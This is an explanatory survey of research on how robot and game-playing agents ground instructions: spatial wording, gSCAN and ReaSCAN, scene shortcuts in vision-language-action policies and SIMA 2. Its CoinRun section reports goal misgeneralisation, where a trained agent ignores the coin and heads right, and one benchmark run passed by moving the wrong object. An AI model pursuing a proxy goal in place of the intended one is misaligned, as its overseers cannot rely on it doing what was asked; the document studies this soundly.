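From a single viewpoint, "the mustard is to the right of the box" and "the box is to the left of the mustard" describe the same arrangement. A robot told to move the mustard so that either description is true must put it to the right of the box. But the only direction word in the second description is "left", and a robot that applies it to the object being moved will put the mustard on the wrong side. Spatial words therefore test whether a robot has matched each object to its role in the relation.

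Abbas, Seraj and colleagues (2026), in *Same Goal, Different Words*, gave such instructions to three world-action models, Cosmos3 Nano and Cosmos3 Edge from Nvidia and FLUX 3 Action from Black Forest Labs. All three controlled a simulated arm. Each of the 12 goals, such as moving the mustard to the right of the box, had three wordings:

- The direct wording is a short command to put the mustard to the right of the raisin box.
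- The target-first wording asks the robot to move the mustard so that "the mustard bottle is to the right of the raisin box".
- The reference-first wording asks it to move the mustard so that "the raisin box is to the left of the mustard bottle".

Each model ran every wording from the same eight starting positions per scene, for a total of 864 runs. A run counted as reaching a stable placement if, for one full second, the requested relation held and the target object was supported, nearly still and out of the gripper. The simulator defined left and right from the robot's position, using a 45-degree cone with a sharp boundary instead of a graded region.

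The reference-first wording lowered the rate of stable placements by 12.2 percentage points on average compared with the target-first wording (95% interval 8.6 to 15.4). This understates the effect on the goals that required a change, because three of the 12 goals were already true at the start of every run and all their runs counted as placements whatever the wording. The following table shows the summed counts for the other nine goals, with each entry out of 24 runs.

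| Goal | Direct | Target first | Reference first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mustard right of box | 19 | 20 | 2 |
| Mustard on box | 12 | 11 | 10 |
| Butter on box | 11 | 6 | 2 |
| Butter left of box | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cube left of bowl | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Cube in front of bowl | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Cube behind bowl | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Left bowl on right bowl | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| Right bowl on left bowl | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| All nine (out of 216) | 74 | 62 | 31 |

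The models reached these nine goals half as often with the reference-first wording. One goal, moving the mustard to the right of the box, accounts for 18 of the 31 placements separating the two wordings. Two more goals involve stacking bowls. Their reference-first wording specified only that one bowl be "underneath and supporting" the other, but the scoring required one bowl to sit inside the other. Leaving out the bowls reduces the average difference to 10.7 points. The effect is real for these scenes, but with so few goals it is hard to say how large it would be on other tables.

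The mustard runs fit the idea that the models followed the direction word. The mustard's goal, which was already true, was to stay to the left of the box, and the reference-first instruction described the box as "to the right". The mustard ended properly in place in 13 of 24 runs with the target-first wording and 3 of 24 with the reference-first wording. The butter box doesn't show the same pattern. Its goal was also already true, but it ended in place slightly more often with the reference-first wording (16 runs against 13).

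An unfamiliar frame of reference probably doesn't explain the difference. No instruction said that "right" meant the robot's right, and the policies also saw the table through two outside cameras. But a policy that consistently used a camera's left and right would fail with both wordings.

### Understanding the sentence and acting on it

To find out whether the models misread the instructions, Abbas and colleagues tested the language model inside each policy separately. It had to name the object to move, the reference object and the final relation, and all three had to be correct. They excluded the bowl-stacking goals, which left ten instructions for each wording.

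| Policy | Target first, text only | Reference first, text only | Target first, with images | Reference first, with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 100% | 89.9% |
| Edge | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 48.3% | 23.3% |
| FLUX | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 100% | 41.7% |

FLUX's language model reversed the relation in all six of its text-only errors. For example, it correctly identified the mustard and the box but answered that the mustard had to end up on the left. (The FLUX policy uses this model only for text, so the model's scores with images are weak evidence about the robot.) Edge's language model also misread four of the ten direct instructions, so its difficulty is broader.

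Nano's language model understood every instruction from text alone. With images and a description of the cameras, it made eight errors, all on the butter box or the cube. It never misread the reference-first instruction to move the mustard to the right, yet the Nano policy failed all eight runs with that instruction. With the target-first wording, the policy reached the placement in all eight runs. The information that the language model could give in an answer evidently didn't control the arm. Finding where it was lost would require intervening inside the policy, for instance by replacing its internal state for "left" with the one for "right".

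The reference-first sentence mentions the box before the mustard in its second half and also replaces "right" with "left", so Abbas and colleagues note that their comparison can't show which change causes the problem. They also tested 16 other sentences that moved the reference object without reversing the direction, such as "Relative to the bowl, place the Rubik's cube to the left." The language models of Nano and FLUX interpreted all of them correctly. Edge's, working from text alone, got five of eight right when the reference object came early in the sentence and eight of eight when it came late. For FLUX, the reversed direction word is therefore the more likely cause. However, these sentences are built differently from the originals, and the researchers didn't test them on the robot.

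A world-action model's predicted video might also show which object the robot is about to move. Abbas and colleagues had two vision-language models label one prediction from each run, but the labels didn't improve forecasts of the robot's errors. The problem may be the labelling rather than the predictions, since the two labellers named the same moving object only 59.1% of the time and the same final relation 20.1% of the time.

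### Which object moved?

The reference-first wording did better on one goal, putting the cube behind the bowl, and all seven of its placements came from Nano. In the run that Abbas and colleagues illustrate, the robot left the cube on the table and picked up the bowl. It moved the bowl far enough forward for the cube to be "behind" it, so the scorer counted a success. The researchers chose this run as an illustration, so we can't tell from it how many of the seven were similar. An automatic check of about two seconds from each of the 864 runs flagged 14 as ones where the robot moved an object other than the target, but nobody has verified all 14, and the check misses most of each run.

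Placements often didn't last, either, because the policies kept moving after they had succeeded. The average success rate was 43.2% when success counted at any time during the run, but 21.8% when it counted only at the end.

*SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) has rules that close both loopholes. The benchmark simulates the SO-101, a 3D-printed robot arm, and includes instructions such as "place the flower pot next to the bottle opener" and "place the spool between the whistle and the tape". The target object must move at least one inch, and the success condition must hold for five seconds. The run fails if any other object moves more than an inch and stays there for five seconds. Under these rules, a robot that picked up the bowl instead of the cube would fail.

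"Next to" is a particularly clean test of roles because the relation is symmetric from any viewpoint. Putting the flower pot next to the bottle opener produces the same relation as putting the bottle opener next to the flower pot, so the two instructions differ only in which object to move. The benchmark has no "left of" task, so it doesn't test the choice of a frame of reference in the same way.

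Hickok trained nine robot policies on the same 3,629 simulated demonstrations and tested them on 916 episodes. The table gives the success rates of four of the policies and of a system in which a language model writes code to control the arm.

| System | One object into a bin | Next to | Between | Move in a direction | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with code and Galaxea 0.5 | 95% | 85% | 81% | 69% | 83.2 |
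| InternW0-Δ | 93% | 42% | 35% | 59% | 61.4 |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 90% | 44% | 34% | 56% | 60.8 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 75% | 40% | 37% | 43% | 45.8 |
| FLUX 3 Action | 31% | 3% | 1% | 3% | 8.0 |

The best policies can reliably pick up and drop a single object but fail more than half of the "next to" and "between" tasks. FLUX's score probably understates its ability, since it was trained on only a fifth of the training data in the time allowed.

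Most of these failures may not be confusions about roles. Hickok labelled the failures of an older policy, GR00T N1.6, by hand. On the spatial tasks, choosing the wrong target or reference object accounted for 21% of the failures on a real arm and 24% in simulation. With familiar objects, the figures were only 9% and 15%, and the most common problem was inaccurate placement, so the policy apparently had more trouble with the region than with finding X and Y. With kinds of object that the policy had never seen, the figures rose to 37% and 49%, apparently because X and Y were harder to find when their names were new to it.

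The system with the language model handles each step separately. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol writes a program that finds the named objects in the image, calculates their positions and plans the placement, while Galaxea 0.5 does the grasping. On 60 selected episodes, GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded 35% of the time when it commanded the arm directly, 67% when it wrote code, and 85% when it wrote code and Galaxea 0.5 did the grasping. Galaxea 0.5 alone succeeded 53% of the time.

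On a real arm, the combined system succeeded in 29 of 45 episodes and Galaxea 0.5 in 24, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap was wider on "next to", where the combined system succeeded in eight of nine episodes and Galaxea 0.5 in two. None of the combined system's 16 failures involved the wrong object, but it knocked the bin in five of them and moved a non-target object in another three. It also took a median of 197 seconds per episode, against 38 for Galaxea 0.5. The benchmark's time limit excludes the language model's processing time.

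## Learning what words refer to in simulated worlds

The robot policy whose failures Hickok labelled by hand chose the wrong object more often when it had never been trained on that kind of object. A robot can't use a name to pick out an object until it has learned what kind of object the name refers to. One way to teach this is in a simulated world, where a program can place objects at random, give an instruction and reward the agent for reaching the object that the instruction names.

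Suppose a room holds two objects, and the agent gets +1 for reaching the named one and −1 for reaching the other. If the named object is on the left in a share q of the episodes, an agent that ignores the instruction and always goes left earns on average

q · 1 + (1 − q) · (−1) = 2q − 1

With random placement, q is 0.5, so this agent earns nothing, while an agent that uses the word correctly earns 1. Training moves the network towards behaviour that earns more, so the agent learns to use the word. But if the named object is always on the left, q is 1 and both agents earn the same, so the reward does not train the agent to use the word.

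This reward depends on which object the agent reaches, whereas behavioural cloning compares the agent's movements with a person's. On a teleological theory that is a good start, since training preserves a state that tracks the object because it does so. But the random placement matters as much as the reward.

### An agent that learned its words from pixels

Hermann, Hill and colleagues (2017), in *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World*, gave an agent a first-person view of a simulated room and a written instruction such as "pick the pink striped ladder". The agent started out knowing no words. Its network had four parts:

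- a vision module that processes each image;
- a language module that reads the instruction;
- a mixing module that combines the two;
- an action module with a memory, which gives a probability for each possible movement and estimates future reward.

Training adjusted all four together to maximise the expected value of

Σₜ λᵗrₜ

where rₜ is the reward at step t and λ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

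The agent learned nothing from reward alone, even after millions of episodes. In this experiment, each episode put two objects in a room and used one of 59 words, each describing a shape, colour, pattern, relative size or relative shade. The only reward came when the agent selected an object, which could take up to 300 steps, so the reward gave it very little information about what it had seen on the way.

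The researchers therefore added auxiliary losses, which train the same network on extra prediction tasks. The network had to predict the next image from the current image and the agent's action, and to predict the words of the instruction from the agent's view. Two further tasks trained it to predict rewards. The agent trained on all four tasks learned fastest.

The link between a word and a feature comes partly from predicting the instruction from the image, which teaches the network which words go with which views whether or not it receives a reward. Such correlations can't settle whether a word is about an object or a pattern. Reward also trains the agent to use the word to decide where to go.

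To test new combinations, Hermann and colleagues used 40 shape words and 13 colour words, which make 520 possible pairs. They trained the agent on about 90% of the pairs and tested it on the rest. Both objects in a test room came from the held-out pairs, so the agent couldn't find the right one by ruling out a familiar one. It followed instructions that used the new pairs, even in a version where it had never met a colour or shape word on its own. It needed fewer training episodes in that version, perhaps because two words carry more information than one.

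The agent also learned "larger" and "smaller" on ten shapes, such as chairs and guitars, and applied them to five new shapes almost perfectly. With "lighter" and "darker", it did clearly better than chance on new colours but made mistakes. The results are learning curves for the best five of 16 runs, so they show what such an agent can learn rather than what it usually learns.

In one task, the agent had to tell a target object from a reference object. It received instructions such as "pick the red object next to the green object" in a room that could hold several red and several green objects, but only one red object beside a green one. "Pick the green object next to the red object" would mean the other object in that pair, so the agent had to use word order.

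Learning this took a curriculum, a series of lessons of increasing difficulty. An agent trained from scratch in a layout with two rooms and a corridor didn't master the task, but one that had first learned it in a single room did. Another task, picking an object in a room with a particular floor colour, took four lessons. The "next to" task used the same six colours throughout, which make only 30 ordered pairs of different colours, and Hermann and colleagues don't report reserving any of these pairs for testing. The agent may therefore have learned the relation or something closer to 30 separate cases.

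### What helps a word carry over

Felix Hill later worked with a different group to study what in an agent's training makes it generalise. In *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent* (2019), Hill, Lampinen and colleagues trained an agent to find every object in a set but to lift only some of them. It succeeded almost every time when asked to lift the others. They also trained it to lift every object but to put only some of them on a bed or a tray, and it then put the rest in the right place over 90% of the time.

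A stored routine for "find a helicopter" wouldn't help with "lift a helicopter". The agent must have learned something about the word that both actions could use. (Lifting was easy to transfer, since in this simulator the movement didn't depend on the object's shape.)

The researchers then varied the training. Accuracy on the training instructions was between 91% and 100% in every condition, so the differences below are in generalisation.

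| Test on new cases | Training condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Find something that is not X | 6 objects | 40% |
| | 40 objects | 60% |
| | 100 objects | 78% |
| Put X on the bed | Grid, whole world seen from above | 40% |
| | Grid, view centred on the agent | 60% |
| | 3D room | 63% |
| Find the object of this colour and shape | Grid, whole world seen from above | 91% |
| | 3D room | 97% |
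| Choose the object of this colour and shape | Still images | 80% |
| | Agent that moves around | 100% |

The agent applied "not" to new words much better after training with a hundred objects than with six. With six, it did worse than chance. When told to find something that was not a box, for example, it was more likely to go to the box. Hill and colleagues suspect that it had learned each "not X" as a list of the other training objects, which doesn't help when X is a new object. With a hundred objects, the general rule was evidently easier to learn than the lists.

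Point of view affected performance on the putting test. Centring the grid on the agent closed most of the gap with the 3D room, probably because the object the agent is about to pick up then always appears in the same part of the image. The six-point gap between the grid and the 3D room on colour and shape could be due to chance, because each condition had only five agents.

Moving around helped too. An agent that walks up to a red ball sees it at many sizes and angles while the instruction stays the same, so no single visual pattern goes with the word. Dretske thought this sort of variety made a state about the object rather than the pattern. The comparison with the network that judged still images isn't perfectly clean, because that network saw the objects only from a distance and also did slightly worse in training.

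In the colour and shape tests, the wrong object sometimes shared the right one's colour and sometimes its shape, so neither word alone was enough to reliably identify the right object. Many later benchmarks for combining words depend on this precaution.

### gSCAN: which combinations need more than appearance

*A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (Ruis, Andreas and colleagues, 2020) introduces a grid world called gSCAN. The network receives a list of each object's colour, shape and size, so it doesn't have to learn to see. It learns from demonstrations instead of reward. A command such as "walk to the small red circle cautiously" comes with the correct sequence of steps and turns, and the network has to reproduce the whole sequence. Each test uses one kind of combination that was left out of the more than 300,000 training examples. The table gives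 the basic network's scores.

| Held out of training | What the test needs | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, only new arrangements | Familiar combinations | 97.7% |
| Calling a yellow square "yellow" | Matching colour and shape | 55.0% |
| Red squares as targets | Matching colour and shape | 23.5% |
| Calling a circle of size 2 "small" | Comparing it with other circles | 35.0% |
| Pushing squares of size 3 | Knowing from pulling that they are heavy | 92.5% |
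| Targets to the south-west | Combining two known directions | 0% |
| "Cautiously", apart from 50 examples | Applying a manner to new commands | 4.6% |
| "Pull" with "while spinning" | Joining a known verb and manner | 22.7% |
| Sequences of more than 15 actions | Continuing for longer | 2.1% |

A learner could pass the tests with yellow and red squares by matching appearances, and often it needs only one of the two words in the description. In *ReaSCAN*, Wu, Ong and colleagues (2021) found that both words were necessary in only 62.7% of the yellow-square cases, and that the colour alone was enough in another 25.2%. The pushing test also relies on appearance, because an object's size determines its weight.

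"Small" is different, because the same circle can be the small one in one grid and the big one in another. Whenever a command mentions size, the grid contains two objects of that colour and shape in different sizes, so an agent that understands "red circle" but ignores "small" will be right half the time. The network scored 53% on commands that gave both colour and size, so it had probably learned nothing general about "small". Hermann's agent could apply "smaller" to new shapes, but its instruction was a single word and the room held only two objects, so it could hardly succeed without comparing them.

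The remaining failures are mostly in choosing actions. When the target was to the south-west, the agent identified it but couldn't produce a route to it. The network's attention was on the right square, and the agent ended in the target's row or column 63% of the time.

These scores reflect the networks of 2020 as much as the tasks. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2021) found in *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN* that a general-purpose transformer with attention between the words and the grid did well on most of the tests. Many of its remaining errors came from combining words in new ways, regardless of what was in the grid. It also needed a lot of data for such a small language.

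### ReaSCAN: a second object in the command

Each gSCAN command mentions only one object, and word order doesn't matter. The scrambled command "cautiously circle red small the to walk" still has only one possible meaning, so a learner that adds up the words and ignores their order could pass. Wu and colleagues wrote longer commands, in which the target might be the object "in the same column as a blue cylinder and in the same row as a small red circle".

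ReaSCAN also adds distractors to the grid, chosen so that particular mistakes lead to particular wrong answers. One distractor fits if the learner ignores half of the description. Another fits if the learner attaches the properties to the wrong objects, for example by looking for a red cylinder and a small blue circle. Being in the same row is a symmetric relation, like "next to", so only the structure of the command determines which object is the target. However, ReaSCAN does not include "left of", so the learner never has to choose a viewpoint.

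Wu and colleagues tested two networks. One was much like the basic network from gSCAN. The other was a graph network, which receives each object as a separate unit and passes information between the units.

| Test | Basic network | Graph network |
|---|---|---|
| Two relations, random distractors | 89.8% | 98.0% |
| Two relations, chosen distractors | 52.8% | 96.9% |
| New phrase "yellow square" | 50.4% | 92.3% |
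| Red squares as new targets | 14.7% | 42.1% |
| New pairs of objects | 52.2% | 69.7% |
| New pair of relations | 39.4% | 52.8% |
| Three relations instead of two | 49.7% | 57.0% |
| A relation inside a relation | 25.7% | 22.1% |

The first two rows are the most useful for designing tests. Their commands have the same form, but the basic network scored 37 points lower when the distractors were chosen to catch partial understanding. A high score with random distractors may mean only that the learner found something roughly like the target.

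The graph network is much better as long as the combinations are familiar. It fails when it has to find the reference object through another object, as in "the circle in the same row as the square that is in the same column as the cylinder". This is a little surprising, because it doesn't have to pick the objects out of an image first. Both networks are small and were trained only on this benchmark, so their scores don't measure the limits of current models.

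### CoinRun: what does the agent go for?

An agent can learn to pursue an object without any words, but we can still ask what it is really pursuing. CoinRun, from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), is a simple platform game in which the character starts at the far left of each level and has to get past obstacles to a coin at the far right. Only the coin brings a reward. Levels vary widely, but the coin is always at the end, which is the case where q is 1.

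In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one the reward was for.

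Counting how often an agent gets the coin can hide the problem, because the coin often lies on the agent's way. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, the standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the small difference may come from the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

"Go to the coin", "go to the end wall" and "go right" all fit the training levels equally well. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to distinguish the last two. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went straight through and kept going right. But the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, with no discernible difference when a coin was visible. The agent had therefore learned two substitutes for the coin, going right in its behavior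 and reaching the wall in its reward estimates.

In another experiment, an agent was rewarded for reaching a yellow line in a maze. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. As with Armstrong's black cats and white dogs, nothing in the training determined whether the target was yellow things or lines, so choosing the gem was a mistake only relative to what the designers had in mind.

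More varied training helps. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it, similar to how a few exceptions were enough in Bahng's experiment with coloured digits. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate study, found that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere. Mazes needed more variation. When Langosco and colleagues varied the position of a piece of cheese within a region in one corner, the agent kept heading for the corner until that region was quite large.

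These experiments show that the coin's position did not control the agent's route, but the network could still have encoded that position without using it.

Nor is it certain that the agent had "move right" as a goal. A policy that had only learned to press the right arrow and jump over things would leave much the same track. Langosco and colleagues propose comparing two probabilities for a path τ and calling the behaviour goal-directed if

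p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

where p_agt averages over agents that each pursue some reward, and p_dev over mechanisms that simply follow some fixed policy. In a small grid world, this gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading for the goal's old location was pursuing a goal, and about 0.07 for one that got stuck when its starting point moved. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger worlds, though, so for CoinRun the word "goal" rests on judgement.

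### Recent agents in games

The agents described so far learned nearly everything from scratch, but recent ones start from a model that already has a large vocabulary. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent of the same name that plays commercial video games. The agent is a version of the vision-language model Gemini Flash-Lite. It receives images of the screen and operates a keyboard and mouse. It learned mostly by imitating recorded human play, and then by reinforcement learning on tasks whose success a program could check.

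Without the training on games, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded on 3.2% of the tasks, and the larger Gemini Pro on 7.0%. Being able to define "campfire" was evidently not enough for a model to reach one in a game. SIMA 2 performed nearly as well as experienced human players in the games it had trained on.

The team also tested the agent on two games that it had never played. In Minecraft, it had some success on 26 of 50 kinds of task, while its predecessor had some success on two. In ASKA, a Viking survival game, it found a campfire that looked unlike those in its training, and its predecessor couldn't. The tasks aren't easy, since people who were new to these games succeeded on only about 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample of the ASKA tasks. The team advises caution in comparing the agent with people, because people tended to run out of time while the agent tended to explore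 badly.

This is much broader than anything Hermann's agent could do, and a policy that only replayed familiar movements couldn't have done it. But "new" mostly means absent from the part of the training that involved acting. There is a lot of Minecraft material online, and Gemini was presumably trained on much of it, as the team acknowledge. ASKA is a better test because it only became available in June 2024. The team also had SIMA 2 walk to named places in photorealistic worlds generated by another model, Genie 3, but they report examples rather than success rates.

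In many of the games, a program checks for success by reading text on the screen, such as a message that the player has picked up wood. A player in a forest would probably gather wood without being told to. The success rates are averages over games and skills, so they don't measure how often SIMA 2 would have done the same thing under a different instruction.

Its commentary doesn't settle this either. SIMA 2 generated the remark "That might be a campfire. I'll go check it out" and then did so. But it learned to make such remarks from examples in which Gemini Pro had written reasoning to fit actions already recorded, so the remarks could accompany its actions without causing them. A better sign is that SIMA 2 went to a red house when asked for the one "colored like a ripe tomato", although that is a single example.

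In ASKA, the team also let SIMA 2 improve by itself. Gemini proposed tasks and scored videos of the attempts out of 100, and SIMA 2 trained on the scored attempts. On a fixed set of tasks, its scores rose close to those of human players and sometimes exceeded them. The reward here depends on how an attempt looks to Gemini, whereas the simulator in Hermann's rooms had a record of the right object. If Gemini mistakes one object for another, SIMA 2 will learn the mistake.

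For the reinforcement learning stage, the team asked people to suggest several tasks that a player could complete from the same point in a game. The same method would make a sharper test of reference if one started SIMA 2 repeatedly from one saved point, gave it a different instruction each time, and recorded which object it approaches.

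## How a robot policy learns to follow the scene instead of the instruction

Robot training data rarely pair the same starting scene with different instructions. People usually set up a table, demonstrate one task on it many times, and then move on to another table. A policy trained on such data can learn a scene shortcut, choosing its action based on the familiar scene when it should follow the instruction.

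### What it costs to ignore the instruction

Let v be the scene, ℓ the instruction and a the whole movement that the person demonstrates. Imitation fits the policy π(a | v, ℓ) to the distribution p(a | v, ℓ) in the data. If the loss is −ln π(a | v, ℓ), the lowest average loss that any policy can reach is H(a | v, ℓ), the uncertainty about the movement that remains once one knows the scene and the instruction. A policy that ignores the instruction can't get below H(a | v). The cost of ignoring the instruction is therefore

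H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ) = I(a; ℓ | v)

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, point out that this can't exceed the uncertainty about the instruction itself:

I(a; ℓ | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | a, v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

If each training scene comes with only one instruction, the scene determines the instruction. The conditional entropy of the instruction given the scene, H(ℓ | v), is then zero, and a policy can fit the training data equally well while ignoring the instruction.

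Now suppose that people demonstrate two tasks on the same table, moving the cup in a share q of the demonstrations and the bowl in the rest. If the two movements differ completely, the movement always reveals the instruction, so H(ℓ | a, v) is zero and the cost is

−q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q)

| Share of the more common task | Cost of ignoring the instruction (nats) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.50 |
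| 95% | 0.20 |
| 99% | 0.06 |
| 100% | 0 |

The instruction is also useful only briefly. Once the arm has visibly started moving towards the cup, a policy can identify the task from the next camera image and copy the rest of the movement without using the instruction. Averaged over a demonstration of 100 steps, even the 0.69 nats is only 0.007 per step.

If the cup is at −1, the bowl is at +1, and a fraction q of the demonstrations reach for the bowl, a policy that ignores the instruction and minimises squared error has an average squared error of 4q(1 − q). This is 1 for an even split and 0.19 for a split of 95 to 5. Many robot policies minimise some other loss, but the pattern is similar, with a smaller error when the split is more uneven.

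Lian and colleagues' derivation shows that when each scene has only one instruction, training doesn't penalise a policy for ignoring the words. They go a little too far in saying that this prevents the policy from learning to depend on the instruction. It might use the words anyway, especially if it started out as a vision-language model that already connects "cup" with cups. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

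### When the scene gives the task away

Lian and colleagues trained one policy with instructions and another without them to test how much a policy can infer from the scene alone. They compared the two on LIBERO and on RoboCasa, a simulator of household tasks.

| Test | Trained with instructions | Trained without |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| LIBERO-Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
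| LIBERO-Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |
| RoboCasa, 24 tasks | 47.8% | 44.7% |

The only large difference is on LIBERO-Goal, whose ten tasks share one scene, so a guess at the task would be right about 10% of the time. A policy that had never received any instruction solved 90% of LIBERO-Spatial, even though that benchmark seems to require understanding phrases like "next to the plate".

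Instructions help a policy more when the training data are more varied. On two large collections of real robot demonstrations, the policy without instructions reached a loss of 0.13, compared with 0.08 for the policy with them. The instructions reduced the loss by more than a third, although Lian and colleagues call the two results comparable.

These experiments show that a policy could do without the instruction, but not that a policy trained with instructions ignores them. The 97.4% on LIBERO-Goal shows that such a policy can use them when the data require it. Testing what it does elsewhere means changing the instruction after training.

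### Nonsense instructions and valid alternatives

In LIBERO-PRO, Zhou and colleagues tested policies by changing the objects, their positions, the wording or the task. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) describes a protocol of 200 attempts for each combination of task suite and change. Zhou and colleagues also tried corrupted instructions, and *LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026) reports that the policies made the same movements even when the text was meaningless. Zhou and colleagues concluded that scores above 90% on LIBERO largely reflect memorised movements.

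However, a meaningless instruction has no correct response. A robot that understands every sentence might still make its usual movement when it hears gibberish, just as a waiter might bring a regular customer the usual drink after not hearing the order. The result shows that the scene is enough to trigger the usual movement, but not that the robot would still make that movement if clearly asked for something else.

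A target replacement test keeps the scene fixed, changes the instruction to name a different object in it, and records which object the agent goes for. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of test on three vision-language-action models fine-tuned on LIBERO: π0 and π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, and the openly available OpenVLA-OFT.

| Policy | Usual instruction: success | No instruction: does the usual task | Valid alternative: does the usual task | Valid alternative: does what it was told |
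|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 78.6% | 0.4% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 45.0% | 9.6% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 60.9% | 13.2% |

π0 shows why the two tests can disagree. Taking away the instruction made it fail most of the time, so one might think that it had been listening. But when it received a valid instruction for another task, it did the usual task more than four times as often as the one requested. It apparently needed some instruction in order to work properly, without paying much attention to what the instruction said. (The column for "no instruction" includes LIBERO-Goal, where the scene gives no clue. Without that suite, π0's figure is still only about 23%.)

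A high score with a contentless instruction can even be a sign that a policy is following the scene. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every LIBERO instruction with a generic command such as "do something", and π0 still completed the usual task 26.25% of the time. The paper's remedy raised this to 62.50%. The policy must have inferred the task from the scene. On LIBERO-Goal, where the scene isn't enough to infer the task, the improved version scored 5.4%. This robustness may be useful when a microphone garbles an order, but it isn't evidence that a policy follows instructions.

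Testing a policy with reworded instructions has the same limitation, because a policy that ignores language will pass any test in which the correct movement stays the same.

### Which object the arm goes for

The valid alternatives in the table come from LIBERO-CF, a benchmark that Fang and colleagues built from LIBERO's scenes. It has 50 tasks in four suites, whose instructions name objects that had only been background, other objects that the robot could pick up, new targets in longer tasks, and objects absent from fine-tuning. Each task gets 50 attempts.

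A robot might go for the right object and then drop it, so the benchmark also records whether the gripper touches the named object. π0.5 touched the named object in 30.8% of attempts and the object from the trained task in 65.6%. X-VLA, a smaller model, touched the named object slightly more often, in 37.3% of attempts. These figures are averages, and results differed greatly between suites. When the named object was a background object, π0 touched it in 70.9% of attempts and the newer π0.5 in 39.3%.

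Fang and colleagues tested whether the policies failed because they didn't know the other objects or couldn't reach them. They removed the object from the trained task and repeated the same instructions. π0.5 then touched the named object in 68.5% of attempts, up from 39.3%, and its success rate rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. Removing an object also leaves fewer things to touch by accident, but that can hardly explain why the robot completed the task more than twice as often. In many of the failures, it must have had the necessary skill and used it on the wrong object.

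The instruction did have some influence. Fang and colleagues plotted where π0.5 closed its gripper across 50 attempts. The grasps clustered around the usual object when the instruction was the usual one or was missing, but spread over both objects when the instruction was a valid alternative.

LangGap also varies other parts of the instruction. Hou and Zhao wrote 59 new tasks for LIBERO's scenes, without moving anything on the table, and tested π0.5 on each task 20 times.

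| What the instruction changes | Example | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The original 40 tasks | 750 of 800 (93.8%) |
| Object to move | The ramekin instead of the bowl | 223 of 760 (29.3%) |
| Destination | Onto the stove instead of the plate | 0 of 260 |
| Which of two identical bowls | The one beside the plate instead of the ramekin | 11 of 100 |
| Action | Open a drawer instead of moving the bowl | 19 of 60 |

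Hou and Zhao conclude that π0.5 ignores the destination more than any other part of the instruction. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks from the totals, because 12 of the 13 destination tasks use scenes from LIBERO-Spatial, and the other was attempted only 20 times. In the LIBERO-Spatial scenes, π0.5 did almost as badly when the instruction changed the object instead, succeeding in 3 of 160 attempts. Most of the successes with a new object came from the other suites.

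It makes sense that LIBERO-Spatial is the hardest, since all ten of its original tasks put a bowl on a plate. But the new tasks in LIBERO-Goal's scene are more revealing, because training there had forced π0.5 to use the instruction. It scored 97% on the ten original tasks but only 30% on nine new tasks with the same objects. A policy can distinguish ten familiar sentences by matching each one to a stored movement, much as the early LIBERO learners could use the label "Task 5", but such a policy would have no movement stored for a new sentence.

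LangGap records only whether the policy succeeded, so it doesn't show which object the arm reached for instead. Behaviour alone also doesn't show whether the policy failed to encode the new target or encoded it without using it, as Jiang and colleagues found.

### More instructions for the same scene

The most direct remedy is to raise H(ℓ | v) by giving each scene more than one instruction, with different movements. Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, do this without recording new demonstrations. Suppose that a recording shows a wheeled robot turning right into a hallway. The method works in four steps:

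- It splits the recording into simple pieces, such as "turn right" and "go forward".
- At each boundary between pieces, it asks a vision-language model what else the robot could have done there. The model might suggest going to the door on the left, with the simple command "turn left".
- A small policy that has learned only simple commands produces the movement for "turn left" from that camera image.
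- The new instruction and movement join the training data as an alternative ending.

Write c for the simple command. Because the movement determines the command, the data-processing inequality gives

I(a; ℓ | v) ≥ H(c | v) − H(c | ℓ, v)

If a junction has four equally common instructions, each with its own command, the first term is ln 4 and the second is zero. Ignoring the instruction now adds at least 1.39 nats to the loss at that junction, where before it added nothing.

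Training with the alternative endings improved the policy's success by 27% on 27 navigation instructions in real hallways, a kitchen and a park. This must mean percentage points, because Glossop and colleagues also say that success roughly doubled. Success also about doubled for a robot arm on tasks where other objects offered a plausible alternative. When no other objects were on the table, the two policies did about equally well, as one would expect if the policy trained without the alternative endings had been relying on the scene.

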